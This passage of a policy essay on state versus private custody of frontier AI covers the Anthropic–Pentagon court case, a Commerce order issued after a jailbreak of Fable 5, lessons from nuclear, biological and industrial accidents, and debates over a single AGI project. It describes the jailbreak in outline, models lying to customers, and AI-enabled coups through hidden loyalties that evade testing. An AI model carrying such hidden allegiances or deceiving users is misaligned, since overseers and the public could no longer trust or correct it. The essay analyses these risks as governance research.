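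The majority also rejected Anthropic's other claims, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a news site that covers AI disputes. It held that any failure to give proper notice did no harm, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth still refused to reconsider. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that the company lost its place because it refused a contract term. It also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without considering each possible use of Claude separately.

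The two courts agree more than the results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They also appear to agree about how Claude works, but they considered different versions of it. Lin considered the model already on the Pentagon's servers, which Anthropic cannot change, watch or switch off, while Katsas considered the next version, which the Pentagon will want and Anthropic will train. The Pentagon already tests each new version before using it, and Lin noted that officials never explained why testing would be insufficient. The majority answered, in effect, that a cautious secretary need not accept the delay and uncertainty of relying on a supplier he distrusts.

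Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" refers to subversive and deceptive acts because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." Anthropic had openly enforced terms its customer had agreed to. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

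Her warning matters beyond this dispute because every major American lab trains its models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao's remark at the same hearing that AI is "a fundamental black box," a description that also applies to all these labs' models. If nobody can fully predict a model and its maker's motives are irrelevant, a defense secretary could probably find that any lab poses a supply chain risk. The secretary would still have to conclude in writing that no milder measure would be enough, but the courts would defer heavily to that judgment.

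Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, was among those who urged the court to take the case (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

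The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. For now the exclusion remains in force.

### Punishing a critic or overruling a company

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when its supplier keeps control over lawful uses. On this view, an elected government acted properly when an unelected company tried to set military policy.

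That is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and perhaps to keep it out of contractors' military work, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs also had to stop using it, or why an aircraft parts maker should have had to stop using it to answer customers' emails. The government was also willing to work with Anthropic when it wanted something. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites.

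The argument that the government abused its power is therefore strong for the wider penalties and much weaker for the exclusion from military systems. The courts also provided some check on that power. Lin temporarily blocked one designation in the spring and struck it down six months after Hegseth announced it, the kind of correction that supporters of state custody expect from a democracy. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller lab might have accepted Hegseth's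 terms without going to court.

### The June directive

The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but did not describe the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The officials had described the evidence only verbally.

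Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow: it unlocked one kind of answer and left the other safeguards intact. A user asked Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. The company said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models on this ground would stop nearly all new releases.

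Commerce chose not to publish its order or its evidence, so the public heard only Anthropic's description of the danger, and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in downplaying it. The secrecy also made the order harder to defend or challenge.

The legal basis for the June order was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that act, Commerce can tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner, including those living in the United States, and to models that had not previously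 needed an export license.

Export law was poorly suited to the danger officials seem to have had in mind. If a jailbreak could help a criminal attack a hospital, it could help an American as easily as a foreigner. Yet the order did not restrict Americans' access, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, and it cut off any foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. Either officials did not expect that Anthropic would have to shut out everyone, or they wanted a general shutdown that export law did not let them order directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

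Defenders of state power can say that this is how an emergency power should work. Officials believed that a model available to hundreds of millions of people had a dangerous flaw, acted without waiting for someone to get hurt, and relaxed the order around the end of June. Anthropic's point that nobody had shown it a harmful result is not a good objection to a precaution. Critics can reply that officials imposed a worldwide shutdown over an ordinary flaw, and that Anthropic was already in court against the administration. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the court fight.

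Later that month, officials placed limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which weakens that suspicion a little. They did so before the launch, which is less disruptive than taking a product away from people who already depend on it.

### Strong powers and few rules

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary 30-day testing. Federal testers could use that time to find a jailbreak while only a few people had the model. In the same order, Trump praised his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers.

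Early testing does not determine what officials will do if testers find a flaw. Anthropic says it worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before its launch. The American government still restricted the model afterwards. A lab needs to know how serious a flaw must be for officials to block a release, who will decide, and how to appeal. By mid-October the American government had not published its testing framework.

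In its statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic asked for rules of that kind, set out in law and grounded in technical facts. Just Security similarly concluded that unless Washington considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be left with only private, one-off orders.

A government can therefore overreach and under-regulate at the same time. If Anthropic was right that other companies' models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the order either left a dangerous ability on sale elsewhere or deprived Anthropic's customers of a useful product with no safety benefit. The order makes sense only if Fable 5 was more dangerous than competing models, and a published test applied to every lab would have shown whether it was.

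In October, President Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, but they agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models.

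The task force also plans a system for labs to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems, which could reduce delays like those that followed OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. The task force's leaders told companies that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." They announced no penalty, but the warning carries weight because labs have seen over the past year that officials can use powers Congress created for other purposes to exclude them from government work or restrict their exports.

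Emil Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a threat, will build the reporting system. A lab might hesitate to report its model's embarrassing behavior to an official who has used the lab's conduct against it. Aviation regulators often protect pilots who report their own mistakes, because pilots would otherwise report fewer of them. The labs' reports will be more complete if Congress limits what the government may do with them.

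### How China steers its labs

The Chinese government has regulated its AI companies early and broadly. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Its models must uphold "core socialist values." The labs remain largely private, but in practice the state decides which chatbots the public can use.

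China arguably has an advantage that the United States lacks, a standing rule that every company can read before it builds a product. But the rule also arguably confirms what Lukianoff and Sacks fear from government control, since officials judge a model partly by its politics. The measures do not apply to systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they do little about the most important danger, a model that causes damage inside the lab.

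The Chinese government also influences AI companies through money and chips. City governments have given AI start-ups vouchers for computing time, as the Financial Times reported in 2024. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. That rule guarantees customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. A lab that relies on those data centers has to adapt its models to their chips, so the government can change the lab's plans without giving it an order. Some labs may lose time because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

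In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict running certain models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It exempts technology that developers have already published. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

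The Commerce Department's June order, by contrast, took effect at once, remained secret, and cut off foreigners who used the models over the internet. In this instance Beijing gave companies more warning and interfered less with their customers. That does not show that the Chinese government is more restrained in general, and a Chinese lab that objects to the final list has little chance of a victory like Anthropic's in California. But it can read the draft, while an American lab has no comparable list to help it predict which model Washington will restrict next.

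## What nuclear, biological and industrial hazards show about custodians

The US and Chinese governments have only a few years' experience of steering AI labs, but states and companies have managed other dangerous technologies for generations. The cases below show how failures happen, including who knew about the danger and whether anyone could act on that knowledge. They became famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often either kind of custodian fails.

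### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), this civilian agency made the country's nuclear weapons and held a virtual monopoly on the technology.

The AEC and other federal bodies also sponsored research on people. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed, identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments conducted between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that probably hurt nobody, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. But doctors often used patients without their knowledge and injected some with plutonium. In several other studies, patients died soon after large doses. Officials kept information secret partly to avoid embarrassment and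 lawsuits. In 1986 a congressional report described experiments on nearly 700 people, but the public outcry came only after a New Mexico newspaper named some of the plutonium patients in 1993.

At least several hundred uranium miners died of lung cancer after breathing radon, a radioactive gas. Private companies dug the ore, but the government bought it for weapons and studied the miners' health while they worked. It neither required the companies to ventilate the mines nor adequately warned the men.

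Hanford, the AEC's plutonium factory in Washington State, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in December 1949, partly to test ways of detecting Soviet plants. That was some 400 times as much as escaped from the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. People downwind learned of it in 1986, when the government published 19,000 pages of records under pressure from local journalists and campaigners. The presidential committee thought such secret releases alone were unlikely to have directly harmed the public. But Hanford's routine work released far more, and dozens of its 177 underground waste tanks have probably leaked. General Electric ran the site for the AEC in 1949, so hiring a private operator did not bring outside scrutiny.

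By 1954 officials feared losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with Britain and the Soviet Union. Congress allowed private companies to run reactors under license. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to promote the new industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to make weapons.

Those duties soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. Before the AEC had decided on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking. The public learned of the experts' doubts because another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed them to Congress. The AEC still refused to give the experts'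 report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority explained that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program." Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Congress got more openness about reactor safety in 1957 because the industry needed its help. Private insurers would cover only $60m per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant unless the government provided more. Congress added $500m of government cover. In the same law, it made the experts' safety reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. Companies kept the reactors, but taxpayers took on most of the insured cost of a disaster.

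By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Our History*. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its safety work to the new NRC.

Making a regulator responsible only for safety also has drawbacks. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, argues that such a regulator ignores the harm done by the alternatives. He recalls an Indonesian nuclear regulator who said he did not care about the problems with coal. Walker and Wellock report that the owners of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied to build it in 1956 and had an operating license by 1960. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973 and waited until 1990 for their license. Lawsuits, protests and two nuclear accidents explain much of that delay, but officials who get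 blame and no credit also have little reason to approve plants quickly.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The treaty that bans biological weapons took effect in March 1975, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts, but it provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its own weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization with tens of thousands of staff that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The army ran other sites, including an anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk.

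In spring 1979, workers there removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over a nearby ceramics factory and beyond. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figures of 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true number is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

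Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Two local pathologists hid tissue samples that showed the victims had inhaled the spores, but they could not publish their findings until the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

Bryan Caplan had this kind of state in mind when he warned that totalitarian rule makes disasters more likely. The accident did not slow the program, because Soviet leaders moved anthrax production to a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat's work only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

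### The stolen hacking tools

Democracies have secret agencies too. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The agency reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, so Microsoft could not fix it. In a confidential review, other federal agencies could argue for disclosing such flaws, but the hospitals and companies that relied on Windows had no say.

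A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the US National Security Agency's hacking tools in August 2016 and released EternalBlue the following April. Nobody has publicly established who took the tools. Microsoft had released a patch in March, apparently after a warning from the agency, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services, and estimated that they canceled over 19,000 appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which the White House estimated did more than $10bn of damage worldwide.

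These thefts are the strongest historical evidence against the claim that frontier models would be secure in government hands. They are also a closer parallel to AI than plutonium is. A stock check may reveal that plutonium is missing, and a thief can make only so many bombs from it. Model weights, like EternalBlue, can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place, and anyone who receives a copy can make more, although a frontier model needs many expensive chips to run at scale. A stolen model could be harder to deal with than EternalBlue was, because Microsoft could repair Windows but no lab can repair or switch off a model running on a thief's computers.

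### Bhopal and the Boeing 737 MAX

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and started a reaction that sent roughly 40 tonnes of toxic gas over the city. The Indian government's count of the dead is above 5,000, and campaigners' estimates are several times higher. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. Its inspectors had listed dozens of safety problems there in 1982, and a local journalist had published warnings. The plant was losing money, and managers had cut staff and maintenance. On the night of the leak, the tank's refrigeration was off and the tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, which would not explain why the safety equipment was not working.

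The Indian state had conflicting roles. Public financial institutions owned about a fifth of the firm, and government inspectors were responsible for policing it. After the disaster, the national government made itself the victims' only legal representative. It first sought about $3bn and settled in 1989 for $470m, or roughly $820 for each of the more than 570,000 people who eventually received awards. Shavell's theory concerns firms too poor to pay for the harm they do, but a rich firm can also avoid paying for much of it if the victims are poor and somebody else negotiates for them.

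A program called MCAS on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, and described the result as catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this test. Boeing had also promised one airline a discount of $1m per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave the company a reason to play down what had changed. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

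The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, and some of those who knew about the simulator test did not report it. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, yet the agency let it keep flying. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did.

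The crashes cost Boeing about $20bn, far more than a second sensor and extra training would have. Boeing's managers seem to have misjudged the odds, unlike the lab in the earlier release example, which knew them. A larger penalty does little to deter people who do not expect an accident.

### Who knew and who could object

| Case | Who decided | Who knew of the danger | Who could object | Harm | How it came to light |
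|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation experiments and Hanford, 1944–74 | Federal agencies, their doctors and contractors | Officials and researchers, often under secrecy rules | Agency staff; many patients did not know | Some deaths among patients; contamination; lasting distrust | Records and press reports from 1986; presidential committee in 1995 |
| Reactor near Detroit, 1956 | AEC, by three votes to one | Its safety experts | One commissioner; Congress, once he told it | Partial meltdown in 1966, nobody hurt | Testimony to Congress before the permit |
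| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet military | Plant staff, then the KGB and some doctors | Nobody outside the state | At least 66 deaths | Yeltsin's admission in 1992; the hidden samples |
| Stolen hacking tools, 2017 | National Security Agency | A small group of officials | Other agencies, in a confidential review | Over $10bn from NotPetya; disrupted hospitals | The thieves published the tools |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary | Managers, workers and a journalist | Government inspectors | Over 5,000 deaths | The leak itself |
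| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Boeing | Test pilots and engineers | The FAA, which Boeing had not fully informed | 346 deaths | Two crashes, then a congressional inquiry |

In most of these cases, someone close to the work recognized the danger beforehand. The AEC's experts could give advice but could not forbid anything, and Union Carbide's inspectors returned to the United States. Inspection helped only when the findings reached someone who could stop the work and had no stake in continuing it.

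The states kept their secrets longer than the companies did. Soviet officials concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths for 13 years, and American officials concealed the Hanford release for 36. Union Carbide and Boeing could hide warnings, but they could not hide the poisoning of a city or the crash of an airliner. But companies can hide harm that builds up slowly. The makers of leaded gasoline paid for most of the research on its safety for about 40 years, and the public learned very late how much lead it was absorbing.

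Counting deaths would not show whether states or companies are safer custodians, because states ran the weapons programs, and making anthrax is dangerous whoever does it. Yet a leak from a company's pesticide plant at Bhopal killed far more people than a leak from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk.

In most of the cases, the same party also had two conflicting jobs. The AEC promoted reactors and licensed them, Boeing's employees checked their own company's aircraft for the FAA, and India held shares in a firm it inspected. The National Security Agency had to both defend computers and break into them. A government that took shares in the labs, as Sanders and Altman propose in different ways, would have the same conflict as India. Aschenbrenner's secret project would be closer to the early AEC, which could also classify the evidence.

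### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

Abolishing the AEC did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. Walker and Wellock note that similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but that nobody had gathered the information and passed it on. By December the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to collect and share such information and to inspect every plant, though it has no legal power to close one.

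The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies largely on chief executives' pride. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives how every company's plants had scored, from one to five. One executive called this "management by embarrassment." INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their language to protect powerful members. It now gives each report only to the plant's owner, which makes the reports franker but leaves the public with less information.

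INPO's hardest early test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers ignored its criticism for years. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO later formed a panel of industry executives, whose harsh verdict led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Taylor and Wolak present this as proof of INPO's power, but the company was also losing money every day its reactors stood idle.

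Nuclear plant safety improved greatly. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, reports in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none by 2011. INPO was not the only cause. Taylor and Wolak also cite changes at the NRC, mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and payment schemes that rewarded reliability.

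INPO had several advantages. Its members believed that another accident anywhere could close them all. As one chief executive put it, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Insurance gave them a more immediate reason to care about safety. Wallace notes that INPO's ratings affect a plant's premiums and coverage, and Reddy, who writes a newsletter, explains that every operator has to contribute if the costs of a major accident anywhere exceed the private cover. The NRC could also close a plant that ignored its peers.

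Regulated prices helped too, because a company could earn little by taking a risk. Taylor and Wolak worry that this no longer holds where plants sell into open electricity markets. A nuclear plant spends about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour that normally sells for $50 to $60, but the price reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about $40,000 an hour above its running costs at the normal price and almost $3m at the peak, so its operator would be strongly tempted to postpone a repair.

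INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, points out that INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, so any plant that breaks the NRC's rules must already have fallen below INPO's standards, and INPO should have corrected the problem by then.

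Other industries have considered copying INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission asked whether oil companies should create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight," according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can help with frontier AI. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been setting up since July could develop into such a body. There are few frontier labs, so their leaders could easily meet.

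But the labs lack most of what made INPO effective. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the oil-spill commission likened nuclear companies to oil companies because both need the government's permission to operate. American labs need no such license. They also compete to release models first, so an inspector from a rival lab would be a commercial threat. It is also unclear whether one lab's disaster would close the others. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear companies police each other partly because society can get electricity elsewhere, whereas banks expect to survive a crisis because the economy depends on them. As businesses come to depend more on frontier AI, the labs will become more like banks in this respect.

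Even INPO is having trouble getting newcomers to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said it was too early or that they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong. That culture developed among companies that had seen Three Mile Island and knew the NRC could shut them down, but many of the newcomers have never run a reactor.

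## Whether one custodian is safer than several

INPO's inspections depended on the nuclear industry having many operators, who understood one another's work and feared one another's accidents. A country with a single frontier AI project would have no such peers, whether a ministry or a company ran it. The dispute over states and firms is therefore partly about how many developers there should be. People who trust private labs because the labs check each other have little reason to defend a private monopoly. Those who want the state to restrain the labs need not want it to merge them.

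Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines in detail what would happen if the US government merged the Western efforts to build AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at human level or above) or closed all but the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson count a project as the only one if nobody else does pre-training, the first stage of training. By that definition, five labs that each need a regulator's permission for a large training run are still five projects. A reader replied that requiring such strict permission is also centralization. The reader is right about the power to stop development, although ownership and the authority to release models stay divided.

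### Racing

A merger would end the race between Western labs, but Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several labs without merging them. Rivalry also has some benefits, since labs examine competitors' models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

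One commenter reported seeing little of this. Labs mostly published safety research with no direct use in products, and customers, including the commenter, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied to them. One author accepted this as a small reason to change his mind but doubted that a typical government project would do better.

Pooling all Western chips might lengthen America's lead over China, but it might also shorten it by prompting Beijing to pool its own. A country with a long lead has time to pause when its AI is about to surpass people, which Davidson and Hadshar consider an especially valuable time for safety work. Suppose, with invented figures, that pooling extends the American lead from six months to twelve, and China's response then cuts it by eight. The lead would be four months, two months shorter than before. American leaders would find it hard to use even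 those four months for a pause if they had presented the pooling to voters as a way to beat China.

Another reader thought the paper had left out the most important effect of a single project, that it would greatly slow progress. The reader cited nuclear fusion, where one very large type of reactor won most of the government money for decades and alternatives went unexplored. Others blamed fusion's delay on materials and electronics that were not yet good enough. The wartime atomic bomb project did move fast, but the reader who cited fusion thought it had almost no existing Western efforts to merge.

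Slowness is a benefit for anyone who wants more time to make AI safe. One author called that position reasonable but did not want bureaucracy to make everyone less competent, including the people working on safety. Readers also pointed out that a single project would be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree, and that it could investigate a warning sign before going further.

### Power

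The main argument against a merger is that it would concentrate power. With no rival labs, few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would be weaker in comparison. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project far more closely than six.

Good design could limit this. Forethought suggests that the project might only pre-train models and test their safety, while many private companies adapt them and compete to sell access. The law could also bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a monopoly would share its models only because a policy required it, and a government can drop that policy, whereas a lab with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very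 powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

One lab could also end up alone at the frontier without any merger, if self-improving AI gave it an advantage nobody could match. The public would then face a private monopoly instead of a state one. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could prevent this by overseeing how the leader trains its models, making it sell cheap access to nearly its best ones, and requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. They also doubt that rising costs must leave only one project. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still profit.

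### Theft

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several would, with more money for each, and it would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might try harder and sooner to steal from it. It could also be harder to guard if it grew large enough, for example if the government replaced three labs of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000.

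A commenter answered with admittedly made-up numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three labs, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance at each falls to 33%, but the chance of stealing the weights from at least one is still about 70%. For three labs to be as safe as the single project, each would have to keep the thief's chance to about 21%.

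One reply is that several labs need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single lab would be, and that the US government could probably bring two to five projects up to RAND's security level 4 (SL4) and perhaps SL5. It has not done so, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still no higher than SL3. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that private companies may be unable to secure very powerful AI, but adds that a careless central project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

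### A tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call this very uncertain. Their conclusion depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and they think a merger would not reduce it much. Someone who thought that catastrophe was likely, and believed a merged project would slow down to prevent it, could accept their analysis of power and still favor a merger.

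They are more confident that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other. Several commenters agreed, and one opposed a near-term merger simply because President Trump would choose who ran it.

### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written with Lukas Finnveden, Davidson and Hadshar returned to the danger of a seizure of power. A coup can fail because people refuse to take part. In August 1991, hard-liners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of those troops, and of the officials needed to run the country afterwards, the plotters would not need their consent.

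| Route | How it could start in a company | How it could start in a government | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one person | A chief executive replaces staff with systems that obey only the chief executive | A president orders military and civil service systems that put the president's commands above the law | Models that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup; no single person in command of them all |
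| Hidden loyalties | Insiders train a secret allegiance into a model that the army later buys | Officials have one inserted under cover of a classified program | Independent audits of training; strict control over who can alter a model |
| Exclusive access | Executives keep the best model for themselves and use it for hacking and political strategy | Officials take the best model and deny it to Congress and the courts | Access for several institutions; disclosure of what the best models can do |

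Hidden loyalties are probably the hardest to find. A model could behave normally in every test and favor whoever it secretly serves only in circumstances the testers never thought to try. If it also helped train the next model, it could pass the loyalty on, and honest staff might then spread it without knowing.

Having several labs helps most against exclusive access, because rivals with models of similar strength could notice a plot and resist it. It helps much less against open loyalty, since a president could order every supplier to build equally obedient models. Its effect on hidden loyalties is mixed. An army that buys from several labs is harder to corrupt all at once, but Davidson and Hadshar note that fierce competition gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would expose a plot.

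The safeguard against open loyalty could conflict with the D.C. Circuit's ruling that training a model to refuse a task can make its supplier a security risk. A defense secretary could accept refusals of plainly illegal orders, but during a disputed election people might disagree about which orders are illegal, and the model would have to decide. It could fail in a real war if it refused too readily, but it would be useless as a safeguard if it obeyed too readily.

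Hadshar told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she wanted several branches of government to have the best AI. A legislature that still drafted and read everything by hand could not keep up with a president who used AI to find every gap in the law overnight. This safeguard works whether governments or private developers own the models, but it requires whoever controls the models to share them with institutions that may oppose the controller.

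### Protection without a protector

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to depend less on any custodian. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up the development of technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power. As an example, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket devices detect it in the air, hospitals make a vaccine from published instructions, and many buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask or stay home when a device warns them, which is enough to end the outbreak.

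Buterin distrusts central control because, he writes, "the center is often itself the source of risk." He suggests that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and says the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He thinks that if superintelligence causes a disaster, a military will most likely be responsible. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety rule, and California's exemption for lawful federal activity supports that prediction.

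But Buterin also criticizes people who would spread AI widely without strengthening defenses. Where attack is easier than defense, he argues, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe until somebody offers protection and stays in charge permanently. Thiel has a similar fear, but Buterin wants to remove the danger that makes people accept such a ruler. According to Big Think, his approach suits a country where only 17% of people trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time.

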